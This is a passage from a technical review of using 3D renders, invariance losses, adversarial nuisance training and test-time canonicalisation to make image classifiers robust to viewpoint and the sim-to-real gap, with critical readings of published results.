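Adding photographs to a fixed set of renders worked much better. Fewer than 10 photographs per 100 renders halved the error rate, and most of the improvement came from the first 300 photographs. Someone who has only renders should therefore try to collect at least a few hundred photographs before refining the renders further. Enlarging the set of renders by turning the camera in steps of about 5 degrees instead of 30 made no significant difference.

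Smutny and Jones also report that adding renders narrowed the gap between accuracy on the training images and on the test photographs, which they interpret as better generalisation. But the gap can also narrow because the training images are harder. Since test accuracy did not rise consistently, the narrower gap is weak evidence that the renders helped.

Neither study shows how the ratio affects the balance between invariance and forgetting, because Dünkel and colleagues tried only one ratio, and Smutny and Jones did not test any nuisance factor separately. A researcher who wants to recognise buses from above could train with several values of r, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, then compare accuracy on ordinary photographs with accuracy on overhead ones.

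### Three training objectives

The usual objective is cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the classifier gives to the correct label:

L_class = −average of log P(correct label)

If a classifier gives "bus" a probability of 90% for a side view and 30% for the same bus from above, the two losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so training will mostly adjust the classifier to fit the overhead view. The formula treats the two images separately, so the classifier becomes invariant only as a by-product of learning to label both correctly.

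A second objective rewards invariance directly by adding a penalty on differences between features. Let x and x′ be two renders of one object with different settings of a factor, and f(x) the features of x:

L = L_class + λ × average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A renderer can produce the necessary image pairs by changing only the camera or only the light.

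The penalty alone would be smallest if every image had identical features, which would make classification impossible. L_class prevents this, but the network can still lower the penalty by dividing all its features by ten and multiplying the weights of its final layer by ten. This leaves its answers unchanged and reduces the penalty to a hundredth of its value. A falling penalty therefore does not prove invariance, and the relative distance is a safer check because this rescaling does not affect it.

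The penalty can also do harm when one of the two views hides the object, as an edge-on view of a painting does. The network can then match the features of the two views only by making those of the frontal view less specific, so such views are better left out of the pairs.

The third objective uses an adversary, a second classifier that tries to name the setting of the factor, such as the camera position, from the features:

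L = L_class − λ × L_nuisance

L_nuisance is the adversary's cross-entropy, which is high when it predicts the camera position poorly. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce L_nuisance and the feature extractor's weights to reduce L. Reducing L means labelling the object correctly while making the camera position hard to predict from the features. A technique called gradient reversal trains both at once.

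1. The network computes the features of an image and passes them to the main classifier and the adversary.
2. The software computes both losses and their gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce each loss.
3. The main classifier and the adversary update their own weights in the ordinary way.
4. Before the adversary's gradient reaches the layers that compute the features, the software multiplies it by a negative number. An update that would have made the camera position easier to read now makes it harder.

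If the adversary can do no better than guess among K equally common settings, L_nuisance equals log K. A probe of the same kind would then measure a dependency degree of zero.

Training the adversary requires the recorded setting of each render but not matched pairs. Photographs usually have no such record, so they can contribute only to L_class. The method becomes risky when the factor and the class are correlated. If only buses appear on roads, any features that identify a bus also indicate a road, and the network can stop the adversary from predicting the background only by becoming worse at recognising buses. As with probes, spreading the classes evenly over the backgrounds reduces this risk.

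### The adversary in video recognition

In 2021, Wei and colleagues tested the adversary on the task of recognising 60 human actions in video. Their dataset records the camera viewpoint, actor and recording environment of each real clip. They split it so that none of the viewpoints, actors or environments in the test clips appeared in training.

They made the rendered clips by animating 3D figures with recorded human movements in Blender, a free renderer. They took the textures of the figures and backgrounds at random from 1,000 photographs and also chose the camera position at random. The classifier was I3D, a video network with starting weights from ImageNet training. They kept λ at zero for the first ten passes through the data, so that noise from the still-untrained adversary would not affect the classifier, and then raised it to 0.05.

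| Training clips and method | Accuracy when all three factors change (%) |
|---|---|
| Real clips | 64.50 |
| Real clips, with adversary | 65.57 |
| Real and rendered clips | 68.75 |
| Real and rendered clips, with adversarial pixel noise | 68.04 |
| Real and rendered clips, with adversary on the rendered ones | 70.40 |
| Real and rendered clips, with adversary on both | 70.64 |

The rendered clips added 4.25 points, and the adversary added another 1.65. Adversarial pixel noise, which another network generates to confuse the classifier, added nothing. This is unsurprising, since pixel noise can't change the angle from which a person is seen.

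The adversary's effect is better isolated than the renders' effect, because the versions with and without the adversary used the same clips, whereas adding renders changed both the variety and the number of clips. A set of renders with a fixed camera, actor and background would have separated the effects of variety and number. Wei and colleagues report no error bars, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.65 points would remain if the experiment were repeated.

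Rendered clips could not replace real ones. A network trained only on rendered clips classified 18.16% of real clips correctly, compared with about 1.7% for guessing. Adding the adversary raised accuracy to 20.40%.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues changed only one factor between training and test. The table gives accuracy (%) on each of these tests.

| Training | New viewpoint | New background | New actor |
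|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips | 70.96 | 87.59 | 87.67 |
| Real and rendered clips | 73.58 | 88.46 | 88.06 |
| With viewpoint adversary | 75.10 | 88.59 | 88.12 |
| With background adversary | 74.43 | 88.89 | 87.71 |
| With actor adversary | 74.78 | 89.15 | 88.63 |
| With all three adversaries | 75.74 | 89.96 | 88.31 |

Renders alone helped most with viewpoint, where accuracy had the most room to improve. Adding an adversary for one factor always raised accuracy on that factor, but it often helped about as much with others. The actor adversary raised accuracy on new viewpoints by 1.20 points, compared with 1.52 for the viewpoint adversary, and it helped more with new backgrounds than the background adversary did.

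This pattern makes it doubtful that the adversary works only by removing information about the chosen factor. Training against any adversary may make the network less likely to memorise its training clips, which would improve accuracy generally. An adversary that had to predict a random number attached to each clip would test this explanation, because it would hinder memorisation in the same way without involving any real factor. The probes show that the network's features contained much less information about a factor after training against the corresponding adversary, but Wei and colleagues measured this on rendered clips.

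Using only real clips and their recorded settings, the adversary raised accuracy on two standard splits of the dataset, from 90.2% to 90.7% on one and from 95.2% to 95.6% on the other. On a different set of videos, training with altered noise, colour and blur lowered accuracy on clean clips from 93.41% to 92.30%, and adding the adversary raised it to 92.73%. This suggests that an adversary can recover some of the accuracy lost by adding variation, although that experiment used edited videos rather than renders.

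### Longer training and an invariance loss

A feature penalty has also worked for held-out combinations. In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) compared it with two changes to ordinary training. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on four datasets: handwritten digits in different positions, photographs of toy vehicles from different angles, photographs of household goods under different lighting, and 3,400 renders of ten cars from ten angles. For each dataset, they varied how many combinations the training images covered, which gave twelve test conditions in total.

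The first change was to keep training after accuracy on familiar combinations stopped improving, which happened within 100 passes through the data. Training usually stops at that point. Sakai and colleagues continued to 1,000 passes and found that accuracy on held-out combinations often kept rising slowly.

They also adjusted batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network using averages over each batch. At test time, the network uses a running average saved from training:

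v(t) = β × v(t − 1) + (1 − β) × m(t)

Here m(t) is the average for batch t, v(t) is the running average, and β is the momentum. The running average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) batches, which is 100 batches at the software's default of 0.99 and 10 at 0.9. The default was too high in almost all their experiments. A lower value made accuracy on held-out combinations fluctuate less, perhaps because a long average includes batches processed with older weights.

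This setting may matter more when batches mix renders and photographs, because at test time the network would rescale photographs using running averages that come partly from renders. Sakai and colleagues did not test such mixtures.

Their feature penalty was the distance between the features of two images from the same category, which could show different objects, angles or lighting. Besides encouraging invariance to the nuisance factor, this would also pull together the features of different objects, such as a minibus and a double-decker in a class of buses. Pairing renders of the same bus would avoid this.

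The penalty raised accuracy on held-out combinations in 11 of the 12 conditions, while longer training and a tuned momentum each did so in 9. The largest gain, 22.2 points, came from longer training. Combining all three was worse than ordinary training in 7 of the 12, so testing each separately is safer than assuming their benefits add up.

Sakai and colleagues chose the settings for each method by accuracy on held-out combinations, in a trial separate from those they reported. Someone without images of those combinations could not have chosen settings this way. They also tried 100 combinations of learning rate, penalty weight and pairing schedule for the penalty, but only five learning rates for ordinary training, which gave the penalty an advantage. A researcher with a renderer can easily make a validation set of held-out combinations, but the final test needs separate combinations.

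Results from the three methods support Madan and colleagues' account of specialised neurons, which respond to one category at every angle. Across all the experiments, specialisation and accuracy on held-out combinations had a correlation of 0.89. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 26 cases where a method raised specialisation, but also in 6 of the 10 where it did not, so specialisation can't be the whole explanation.

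These networks started from random weights, so they had no earlier training to lose. Ten times as many updates could do more harm to a pretrained model, particularly if the batches contain few photographs. Accuracy on photographs should then help to decide when to stop training.

In robotics, *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) combined a similar penalty with renders and real images of static scenes. Success rates were over 18% higher than with images from generative models.

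### Training on the hardest viewpoints

Choosing camera angles at random spends many renders on views that the classifier already handles well. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, instead searched for the angles at which it failed and trained on those. They call the method VIAT. It has no second classifier that guesses the camera position, and "adversarial" refers to the search for difficult views. Its objective has two nested parts:

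min over W of Σ max over p of [average L_class at viewpoints drawn from p + λ × H(p)]

The sum runs over the objects, W is the classifier's weights, and p is a distribution of camera positions for one object. The inner part searches for the p that maximizes the loss, and the outer part adjusts W to reduce that loss. H(p) is the entropy of p, which is larger when the positions are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a single bad angle, and training would correct the classifier's errors at that angle but miss errors at others.

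The researchers started with 1,000 synthetic 3D objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and used 900 of them for training. They made images of each object from multiple viewpoints and fitted a neural radiance field to them, a model that can generate views of the object from new positions. The training views came from these fitted models, not directly from a conventional renderer.

For each object, the software tried many camera positions and shifted 15 clusters of positions towards those with high loss. It then sampled views from the clusters and mixed them with ImageNet photographs, one view for every 32 photographs. Repeating the whole search for every update would have been too slow, so after the first pass the software updated only one object per class at a time. High-loss positions tend to be similar within a class, so it sometimes reused one object's positions for another.

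The table compares the accuracy (%) of this method with that of adding renders from common or random angles. The hard views show objects left out of training.

| Added views | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, hard views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, hard views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 29.10 |
| Common angles | 85.76 | 19.30 | 92.78 | 46.48 |
| Random angles | 85.82 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 67.34 |
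| Hard angles (VIAT) | 85.70 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 83.13 |

Training on common angles already helped both networks, probably because they got used to the look of the renders. Random angles added 14 points for ResNet-50 and 21 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which is good evidence that the variation itself mattered. Hard angles added another 26 and 16 points, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by at most 0.32 points.

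VIAT used a much smaller share of artificial images than Dünkel and colleagues, who used an even mixture, and it lost much less accuracy on photographs. This is consistent with the view that a small r may limit forgetting, but the two studies also differ in their images, classes and training methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of r.

The large gains on hard views also overstate the practical benefit, because a similar search produced both the training views and the test views. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from 35.92% to 37.39%, while training on random angles raised it only to 36.02%. VIAT also raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and by 1.5 points on ImageNet-R. Since these two sets do not focus on viewpoint, the similar gain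 on ObjectNet may reflect a general improvement more than greater viewpoint invariance.

Ruan and colleagues also built ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 hard views. A transformer trained with VIAT scored 75.49% on it, while the best of 40 models trained without VIAT scored 29.37%. The comparison is probably unfair, because the test set's 1,000 objects appear to be the same ones shown in VIAT's training views.

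Maximising the loss also fails to distinguish views that are hard for this classifier from views that hide the object. A painting seen edge-on has a high loss, but training on it may only teach the classifier to guess from irrelevant details. Filtering out views in which people can't identify the object would reduce this risk.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applies viewpoint training to models that learn from images and text, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The table shows accuracy (%) for three versions of OpenCLIP, which chose among class names without a specially trained classifier.

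| OpenCLIP model | ImageNet photographs, after tuning | ImageNet-V+, before | ImageNet-V+, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 67.8 | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.7 | 44.2 | 61.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 77.3 | 53.2 | 69.8 |

Accuracy on ImageNet photographs changed by at most 2.1 points, which the study describes as maintained performance. Tuning adjusted only a small part of each model (for example, 6.6 million of the 151 million parameters in ViT-B/32). Leaving most weights unchanged is another way to limit forgetting, and it can be combined with a low share of renders in the training data. After tuning, each model was still about 8 points less accurate on the hard views than on the photographs.

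### Changing the image at test time

All these methods build invariance into the model before anyone uses it. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the classifier as it is and changes the image. Given a picture of a truck from an unusual angle, the method, called canonicalisation, generates pictures of the truck from other angles and gives the most typical one to the classifier.

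For viewpoint, the method uses TRELLIS, a model that constructs a 3D object from one picture, and renders that object at 30-degree intervals. It scores each view x with an energy, where a lower value means a more typical picture:

E(x) = γ₁ × E_CLIP(x) + γ₂ × E_diffusion(x)

E_CLIP is low when CLIP strongly matches the picture to one of the class names. E_diffusion is low when Stable Diffusion can accurately remove noise added to the picture, which tends to be easier for the kinds of picture it was trained on. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set the weight of each part.

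Singhal and colleagues ranked views of rendered objects by how well a fine-tuned CLIP recognised them. On the worst views, canonicalisation raised its accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%. In videos of real objects, accuracy rose by 43.8 points on frames where the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3, and by 26.8 points on frames where that probability was below 0.5.

These gains apply to images the researchers selected because the classifier did badly on them. Almost any change to such an image is more likely to help than hurt, while on an easy view the same procedure could replace a good image with a worse one. The average gain over all the images a classifier processes in use would therefore be smaller. The researchers also removed the backgrounds in the viewpoint experiments, so the results do not show how well the method works on complete photographs.

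The method cannot recover details that the original picture does not show. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees loses no information, so software can undo it exactly. But a picture of a bus from above does not show its doors, so TRELLIS has to fill them in. Singhal and colleagues therefore claim only approximate invariance to viewpoint. Even exact invariance would not help if the method turned every view of a bus into the same misleading picture.

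Canonicalisation moves the cost from training to use. With N candidate views, the cost per image is

N × (C_transform + C_energy + C_inference)

The three terms are the computation needed to produce a view, score it and run the model. A classifier trained on renders takes no longer to run than one trained without them, which is a strong argument for training if a camera must classify thousands of pictures an hour. Someone with a few difficult pictures and no suitable 3D models might prefer canonicalisation. Applying canonicalisation only to unusual pictures would reduce the computation. In a preliminary test, the energy distinguished upright images from rotated ones with 95% accuracy, but recognising an awkward 3D viewpoint is probably harder.

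The main viewpoint experiments compare canonicalisation with an unmodified classifier, not with VIAT, so they don't show whether canonicalisation or VIAT works better. The two approaches can also work together. In a small experiment on flat images rotated in steps of 45 degrees, a network reached 72% accuracy with rotated training images, 72.1% with canonicalisation and 73.2% with both.

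## Whether the gains carry over to photographs

Training on the hardest camera angles with VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 51 percentage points on artificial views but by only 1.5 on ObjectNet's photographs. A classifier that has learned to recognise rendered buses from above may therefore still misclassify photographs of real buses taken from that angle.

### Causes of the sim-to-real gap

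A network that trains on both renders and photographs can learn to process them separately if it can tell them apart. As a simplified picture, let r(x) be 1 if image x is a render and 0 if it is a photograph. The network could then compute its features as

f(x) = r(x) × g(x) + (1 − r(x)) × h(x)

Suppose a network processes renders and photographs through separate layers, and training on one kind of image changes only the layers for that kind. If the renders show buses from all angles and the photographs show them from the side, the layers for renders become invariant to viewpoint but the layers for photographs do not, so the renders do not help the network classify an overhead photograph of a bus. Real networks share layers between the two kinds of image, so the separation is unlikely to be this complete, but even partial separation would reduce the benefit.

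Measuring the relative distance between features on both renders and photographs would help to show whether the invariance carries over. If moving the camera around a real bus shifts the features much further than moving it around a rendered bus, it has not. The risk of this failure is probably greater when the renders cover only some classes, because the classifier can then use the look of a render to help predict the label.

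A classifier can also learn cues that only the renderer produces. Tang and Jia, for instance, rendered each object in an empty scene and then placed it over a background image. The light on the object may not match the background's, and the outline may be unusually clean. A classifier could use that outline to find the object's shape, which would work on every render but fail on photographs. Varying the camera or material doesn't remove the cue, because the outline is there at every setting.

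Photographs also differ from renders in what they show. A photographed bus may have people in front of it or extend beyond the frame, and its design may not resemble any of the 3D models. More realistic surfaces and lighting would not remove these differences if every rendered scene still contained one whole object.

### Classifiers trained only on renders

Tang and Jia measured the accuracy gap between renders and photographs, using the ten classes and the fully randomised renders from their comparison of factors. They trained each network on 12.8 million different renders, in 200,000 updates with batches of 64. They then tested it on new renders and on photographs of the same classes from the VisDA-2017 benchmark. Weak augmentation means random crops and flips. Strong augmentation also changes pixel values, for example with colour jitter.

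| Network | Augmentation | New renders (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 98.19 | 25.04 |
| | Weak | 98.10 | 27.47 |
| | Strong | 96.26 | 42.82 |
| ViT-B | None | 76.34 | 30.10 |
| | Weak | 73.93 | 29.92 |
| | Strong | 64.26 | 30.89 |
| Mixer-B | None | 90.22 | 28.54 |
| | Weak | 90.32 | 29.11 |
| | Strong | 84.16 | 36.50 |

Without augmentation, ResNet-50 classified new renders almost perfectly but got only a quarter of the photographs right. Part of that 73-point gap may be because the photographs are harder to classify. Comparison with a classifier trained on other photographs of the ten classes would show how much of the gap comes from training on renders.

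ResNet-50 also scored 96.39% on renders without backgrounds, and Tang and Jia conclude from results like this that their classifiers did not learn shortcuts. The test rules out strong reliance on the background, but not reliance on cues in the object's surface, which removing the background would leave in place.

Training on more renders did little to improve accuracy on photographs. When ResNet-50 trained on a fixed set of 120,000 renders, seeing each about 107 times, it scored 87.63% on new renders and 23.35% on photographs. Replacing the repeats with fresh renders added 10.6 points on renders but only 1.7 on photographs. Tang and Jia also kept doubling the size of the fixed set until it reached 12.8 million. Accuracy on renders came close to 100%, but accuracy on photographs almost stopped rising from 1.6 million upwards. Enlarging the network also gave diminishing gains in a test of three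 versions of MLP-Mixer with 18 to 207 million parameters.

VisDA-2017's own renders vary only the camera angle and the light, so comparing them with renders that also vary the scale, material and background is a rough test of whether the extra variation helps on photographs. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy (%) on photographs after training on each set.

| Augmentation | VisDA renders | Tang and Jia's 120,000 renders |
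|---|---|---|
| None | 22.02 | 23.35 |
| Weak | 25.95 | 23.97 |
| Strong | 33.07 | 42.24 |

The set with more varied nuisance factors had a clear advantage only under strong augmentation, where it led by 9 points. Even there, the lead was only 0.3 points for ViT-B. The two sets also differ in their 3D models and renderer, so the 9-point lead may not come entirely from the variation.

The network trained on VisDA's renders without augmentation correctly classified 11.25% of Tang and Jia's renders, about the same as guessing. Removing the backgrounds made little difference (11.72%). A classifier trained on one set of renders can evidently fail on another as badly as on photographs, as one would expect if it had learned cues specific to one renderer. The network may also have failed because it had never seen objects in random materials.

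### Augmentation and the "zero-sum game"

When training images never repeat, stronger augmentation tends to lower accuracy on renders and raise accuracy on photographs, which Tang and Jia describe as a kind of zero-sum game. They explain that strongly augmented training images resemble the unaugmented test renders less and photographs more.

The reported figures don't fit the description of a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. Going from no augmentation to strong augmentation, ResNet-50 lost 1.9 points of accuracy on renders and gained 17.8 on photographs. Mixer-B lost 6.1 and gained 8.0, while ViT-B lost 12.1 and gained 0.8. When ResNet-50 was trained on a fixed set of 120,000 renders, augmentation raised its accuracy from 87.63% to 94.86% on renders and from 23.35% to 42.24% on photographs, because it supplied variety that the repeated images lacked.

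Because the aim is to classify photographs, losing accuracy on renders matters only if the classifier has lost some invariance that would have helped it with photographs. Testing it on photographs taken from unusual angles would show whether it has.

For ResNet-50, augmenting the training images improved accuracy on photographs far more than rendering more of them. Training on 120,000 renders with strong augmentation gave 42.24% accuracy on photographs, 17 points more than training on 12.8 million renders without augmentation. Colour jitter may help by making the renderer's exact colours and contrasts less useful as cues. Random resized crops may help because photographs often show only part of an object. Tang and Jia applied these changes together, so their results don't show which mattered.

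### Pretraining on renders

Renders looked more useful for pretraining. Tang and Jia pretrained ResNet-50 on various image sets, fine-tuned it on 130,725 of VisDA's renders, and tested it on 46,697 photographs of the ten classes.

| Pretraining images | Number of images | Pretraining updates | Accuracy on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.89 |
| Renders | 120,000 | 200,000 | 47.73 |
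| Photographs of the ten classes | 25,686 | 200,000 | 42.74 |
| Both of these sets | 145,686 | 200,000 | 49.61 |
| Renders | 12.8 million | 200,000 | 47.50 |
| Renders | 12.8 million | 1.2 million | 51.22 |
| All of ImageNet | 1.28 million | 200,000 | 40.37 |
| All of ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1.2 million | 54.69 |

At 200,000 updates, renders scored 5 points higher than the small set of photographs, and the two together scored highest. Tang and Jia conclude that renders were better than photographs for pretraining, and recommend adding a few photographs to large rendered sets.

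The conclusion depends on the length of training. With 1.2 million updates, pretraining on ImageNet overtook pretraining on renders and led by 3.5 points. The small set of photographs was also at a disadvantage, because training for 200,000 updates meant about 500 passes through it, which encourages memorisation.

The order of training is a more serious problem. All the networks finished by training on renders, so those that began with photographs may have forgotten some of what they learned from them. Someone with 25,686 labelled photographs would more sensibly use them last or mix them into every batch. The table shows which images are good to train on first when renders come last, but it doesn't show that renders are better than photographs for training a network to classify photographs.

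Unlabelled photographs can help too. Domain adaptation methods train on labelled renders and unlabelled photographs, and many train the model to produce similar features for both. For a classifier pretrained on 120,000 renders, one such method, MCD, raised accuracy from 47.73% to 55.23%. Without pretraining, all five methods that Tang and Jia tried did worse than training on renders alone. The unlabelled photographs were also the test photographs, so accuracy on new photographs might be lower.

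Even a network pretrained on ImageNet can do badly on photographs after training on randomised renders. Tang and Jia made two larger benchmarks, with 12,000 renders per class. ResNet-50 scored 51.89% on photographs of 49 classes, and 22.03% on photographs of 39 classes that appear in complex scenes with other objects. The best adaptation method raised these figures to 61.52% and 27.14%. The low score on the second set is consistent with differences in content causing part of the gap between renders and photographs, because each render shows one object over an unrelated background. However, that set may be hard to classify whatever the training images.

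### Separating the factors in photographs

One accuracy figure for all photographs can't show whether training on varied viewpoints made a classifier less dependent on viewpoint. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark that tests five factors separately: object shape, pose, texture, context and weather.

The training photographs come from PASCAL3D+, a collection in which people recorded each object's pose by aligning a 3D model with it. Zhao and colleagues chose ten classes, including buses, cars, chairs and sofas. For the test images, they searched the web with phrases such as "car+hotdog" and discarded pictures that were unusual in several ways at once. They also divided PASCAL3D+ so that the test set's poses and shapes were absent from training, and three annotators removed training photographs that looked too much like test ones.

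The design suits the question about renders because a renderer can supply poses that the training photographs lack, and accuracy on the test photographs shows whether that helped. If renders from varied viewpoints raised accuracy on unusual poses but not in unusual weather, the varied viewpoints would be the likely reason, whereas an equal rise for every factor would more likely reflect a general improvement.

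*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) increased the benchmark's number of unusual test images to 13,762 and added a sixth factor, occlusion, by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over the objects. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the training photographs. AugMix augments a picture by blending several edited copies of it with the original.

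| Unusual factor | First version | First version, AugMix | Second version | Second version, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 87.6 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| Shape | 73.2 | 73.0 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Pose | 73.8 | 73.3 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Texture | 76.2 | 82.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Context | 78.7 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Weather | 69.2 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 74.5 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 58.5 | 59.7 |

AugMix shows why separate tests are necessary. In the first version, it raised average accuracy over the five factors by 3 points, but all of the gain came from texture, context and weather. Accuracy on unusual shapes and poses did not improve, which is unsurprising because AugMix only edits pixels.

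The ranking of the factors is less stable. Weather did the most harm in the first version and context the least. In the second version, context did more harm than any factor except occlusion, and pose did the least. AugMix's 6-point gain on texture also disappeared. The ranking evidently depends on which photographs the researchers found, so neither version is a safe guide to which factors matter most in general.

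The first version has only about 520 photographs per factor, so the half-point loss on pose that Zhao and colleagues attribute to augmentation could easily be due to chance. On the second version's 1,426 images of unusual poses, AugMix made almost no difference.

Zhao and colleagues also crop each photograph to the object before classification, which removes much of the context. Object detection uses the whole picture, and in the first version unusual contexts hurt detection far more than classification, lowering the detector's score from 72.6 to 35.6.

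Combining unusual factors reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the first version, accuracy fell by 11.4 points on photographs with an unusual pose, 6.5 on those with an unusual context, and 24.5 on those with both, compared with a sum of 17.9. A classifier that has learned to recognise buses seen from above in ordinary surroundings may therefore still fail when the bus is also in a strange place, and renders that vary one factor at a time would not prepare it for that.

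### Realistic surfaces on rendered shapes

One way to address the sim-to-real gap is to control shape and viewpoint with a renderer but generate the final image with a diffusion model. *Generating Images with 3D Annotations Using Diffusion Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, 3D-DST, which makes an image in four steps.

1. The software picks one of about 30 3D models for the class and renders it from a random direction and distance.
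2. An edge detector reduces the render to a line drawing, which keeps the object's geometry but discards its surface and the light.
3. A language model expands the class name and the 3D model's tags into a description of a plausible colour, background and weather.
4. Stable Diffusion paints a picture from the description, while an add-on called ControlNet makes it follow the lines.

The camera position remains known, as in ordinary rendering. Ma and colleagues chose the range of viewpoints by class, so that, for example, school buses and coffee mugs appear from all sides but laptops and microwaves only from the front. In a sample of 120 text-to-image pictures of cars and buses made without 3D models, a few viewing directions were much more common than others.

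Ma and colleagues used 3D control to generate 2,500 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. They pretrained networks on these images for 300 passes, then fine-tuned them on photographs of the same classes for another 300. The baseline networks trained only on the photographs, for 600 passes. Pretraining raised the accuracy of DeiT-B, a vision transformer, from 84.28% to 88.11% on ImageNet photographs and from 50.53% to 56.74% on the artworks and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Pretraining on text-to-image pictures without 3D control slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets.

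All seven networks in the main comparison improved on both tests, by an average of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. The gains on photographs were smaller for networks that started with higher accuracy. ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network, improved from 91.34% to 92.18%. With 5,000 test photographs and results that differ on 10% of them, this 0.8-point gain is less than two standard errors, so ConvNeXt-S alone would be weak evidence.

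The baseline was not quite fair because the 3D-DST networks received about 50% more updates. The networks made equal numbers of passes over their training data, but a hundred ImageNet classes contain roughly 128,000 training photographs, compared with 250,000 generated images. The experiment also did not test the effect of adding more photographs, and part of the gain on ImageNet-R may come from the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion rather than from the 3D models.

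Ma and colleagues used OOD-CV to test pose estimation instead of classification. A ResNet trained with 3D-DST images estimated an object's orientation to within 30 degrees in 52.75% of the photographs, compared with 50.38% for one trained without those images. In ordinary photographs, the share rose from 82.33% to 84.22%. The two gains are similar, and the OOD-CV figure combines viewpoint with weather, texture and all the other factors, so the results don't show whether the network became less sensitive to unusual viewpoints.

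The method is also weakest on unusual viewpoints, where renders should be most useful. People who checked a sample of the pictures judged that about 75% matched both the line drawing and the description. The failures included cars seen from below and guitars seen from the side. Stable Diffusion was presumably trained on few such pictures, so it may produce a more typical view instead of following the lines, which would make the recorded camera position wrong. A conventional renderer draws the object from the camera position it is given, so the record stays correct.

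Ma and colleagues filtered out bad images by training a pose estimator on part of the generated set and using it to find images in the rest whose recorded pose looked wrong. The filter removed many failures but also some good images. Rare viewpoints seem particularly likely to be lost this way because the estimator trained on fewer examples of them.

### Evidence that realism matters

Researchers still disagree about whether renders have to look realistic. Ma and colleagues make one of the more direct comparisons, because they also pretrained two networks on ordinary renders and on other generated images.

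| Pretraining images | DeiT-S, photographs (%) | DeiT-S, ImageNet-R (%) | ConvNeXt-S, photographs (%) | ConvNeXt-S, ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.56 | 49.61 | 91.34 | 67.19 |
| Text-to-image pictures | 84.80 | 50.83 | 91.26 | 67.50 |
| Diffusion pictures that follow the edges of ImageNet photographs | 85.20 | 48.69 | 91.08 | 69.29 |
| Renders over flat background pictures | 84.96 | 50.92 | 91.50 | 68.42 |
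| Renders inside 3D environments | 87.50 | 54.81 | 91.66 | 68.17 |
| 3D-DST | 88.96 | 56.65 | 92.18 | 69.69 |

3D-DST did best in every column, which suggests that realism helps. But for DeiT-S, plain renders inside 3D environments gave two-thirds of 3D-DST's gain on photographs and three-quarters of its gain on ImageNet-R. Diffusion images based on the edges of real photographs had realistic surfaces but no new viewpoints, and they gave a gain of only 0.6 points on photographs. New geometry therefore seems to have contributed more than realistic surfaces, though no experiment tested this properly by using 3D-DST with a fixed camera.

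The way the background was added also affected DeiT-S's accuracy. Ma and colleagues used 100 panoramas as environments, which light the object as well as surround it. DeiT-S scored 2.5 points higher on photographs and 3.9 points higher on ImageNet-R when trained with these renders than with renders pasted over flat pictures. This is consistent with the mismatched light and clean outlines of pasted renders giving a classifier cues that photographs lack. ConvNeXt-S hardly benefited on photographs and did slightly worse on ImageNet-R, so the benefit may be limited to networks that learn less well from the photographs alone.

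Older work on detection also gives some support to realism. In *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014) used renders of 20 kinds of object to train detectors based on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. When AlexNet had previously been trained only on ImageNet, renders with photographic surfaces and backgrounds were among the best training data. Fine-tuning all its layers on 2,000 such renders raised the detector's score on photographs from 18.9 to 22 out of 100, and adding five photographs per class raised it to 28.

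Peng and colleagues then tested detectors on product photographs from Amazon. A detector trained on 775 renders with the original surfaces of the 3D models scored 46.25, while one trained on 795 webcam photographs of the same classes scored 38.91. Training on renders with uniform grey surfaces gave considerably worse results than training on those with the original surfaces. Both rendered sets had plain white backgrounds, which would be unrealistic for most purposes but match most of the product photographs. Resemblance to the test images helped here, and renders can resemble them more closely than photographs taken elsewhere do.

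### Evidence that variety matters more

In the same project, Peng and colleagues obtained a different result after fine-tuning AlexNet on photographs of the 20 classes. They then froze the network's features, trained only the final classifiers on renders, and compared surfaces and backgrounds. *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2015) reports the scores, which are again for detection in photographs.

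| Background | Surface of the object | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | Photographic texture | 28.9 |
| Grey photographs | Photographic texture | 31.2 |
| White | Photographic texture | 31.2 |
| White | Uniform grey | 30.1 |

Grey objects on a white background worked at least as well as objects with photographic surfaces and backgrounds. Peng and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned network was largely invariant to colour and texture. Grey objects over photographic backgrounds scored 6 to 9 points lower, perhaps because they don't stand out from the background.

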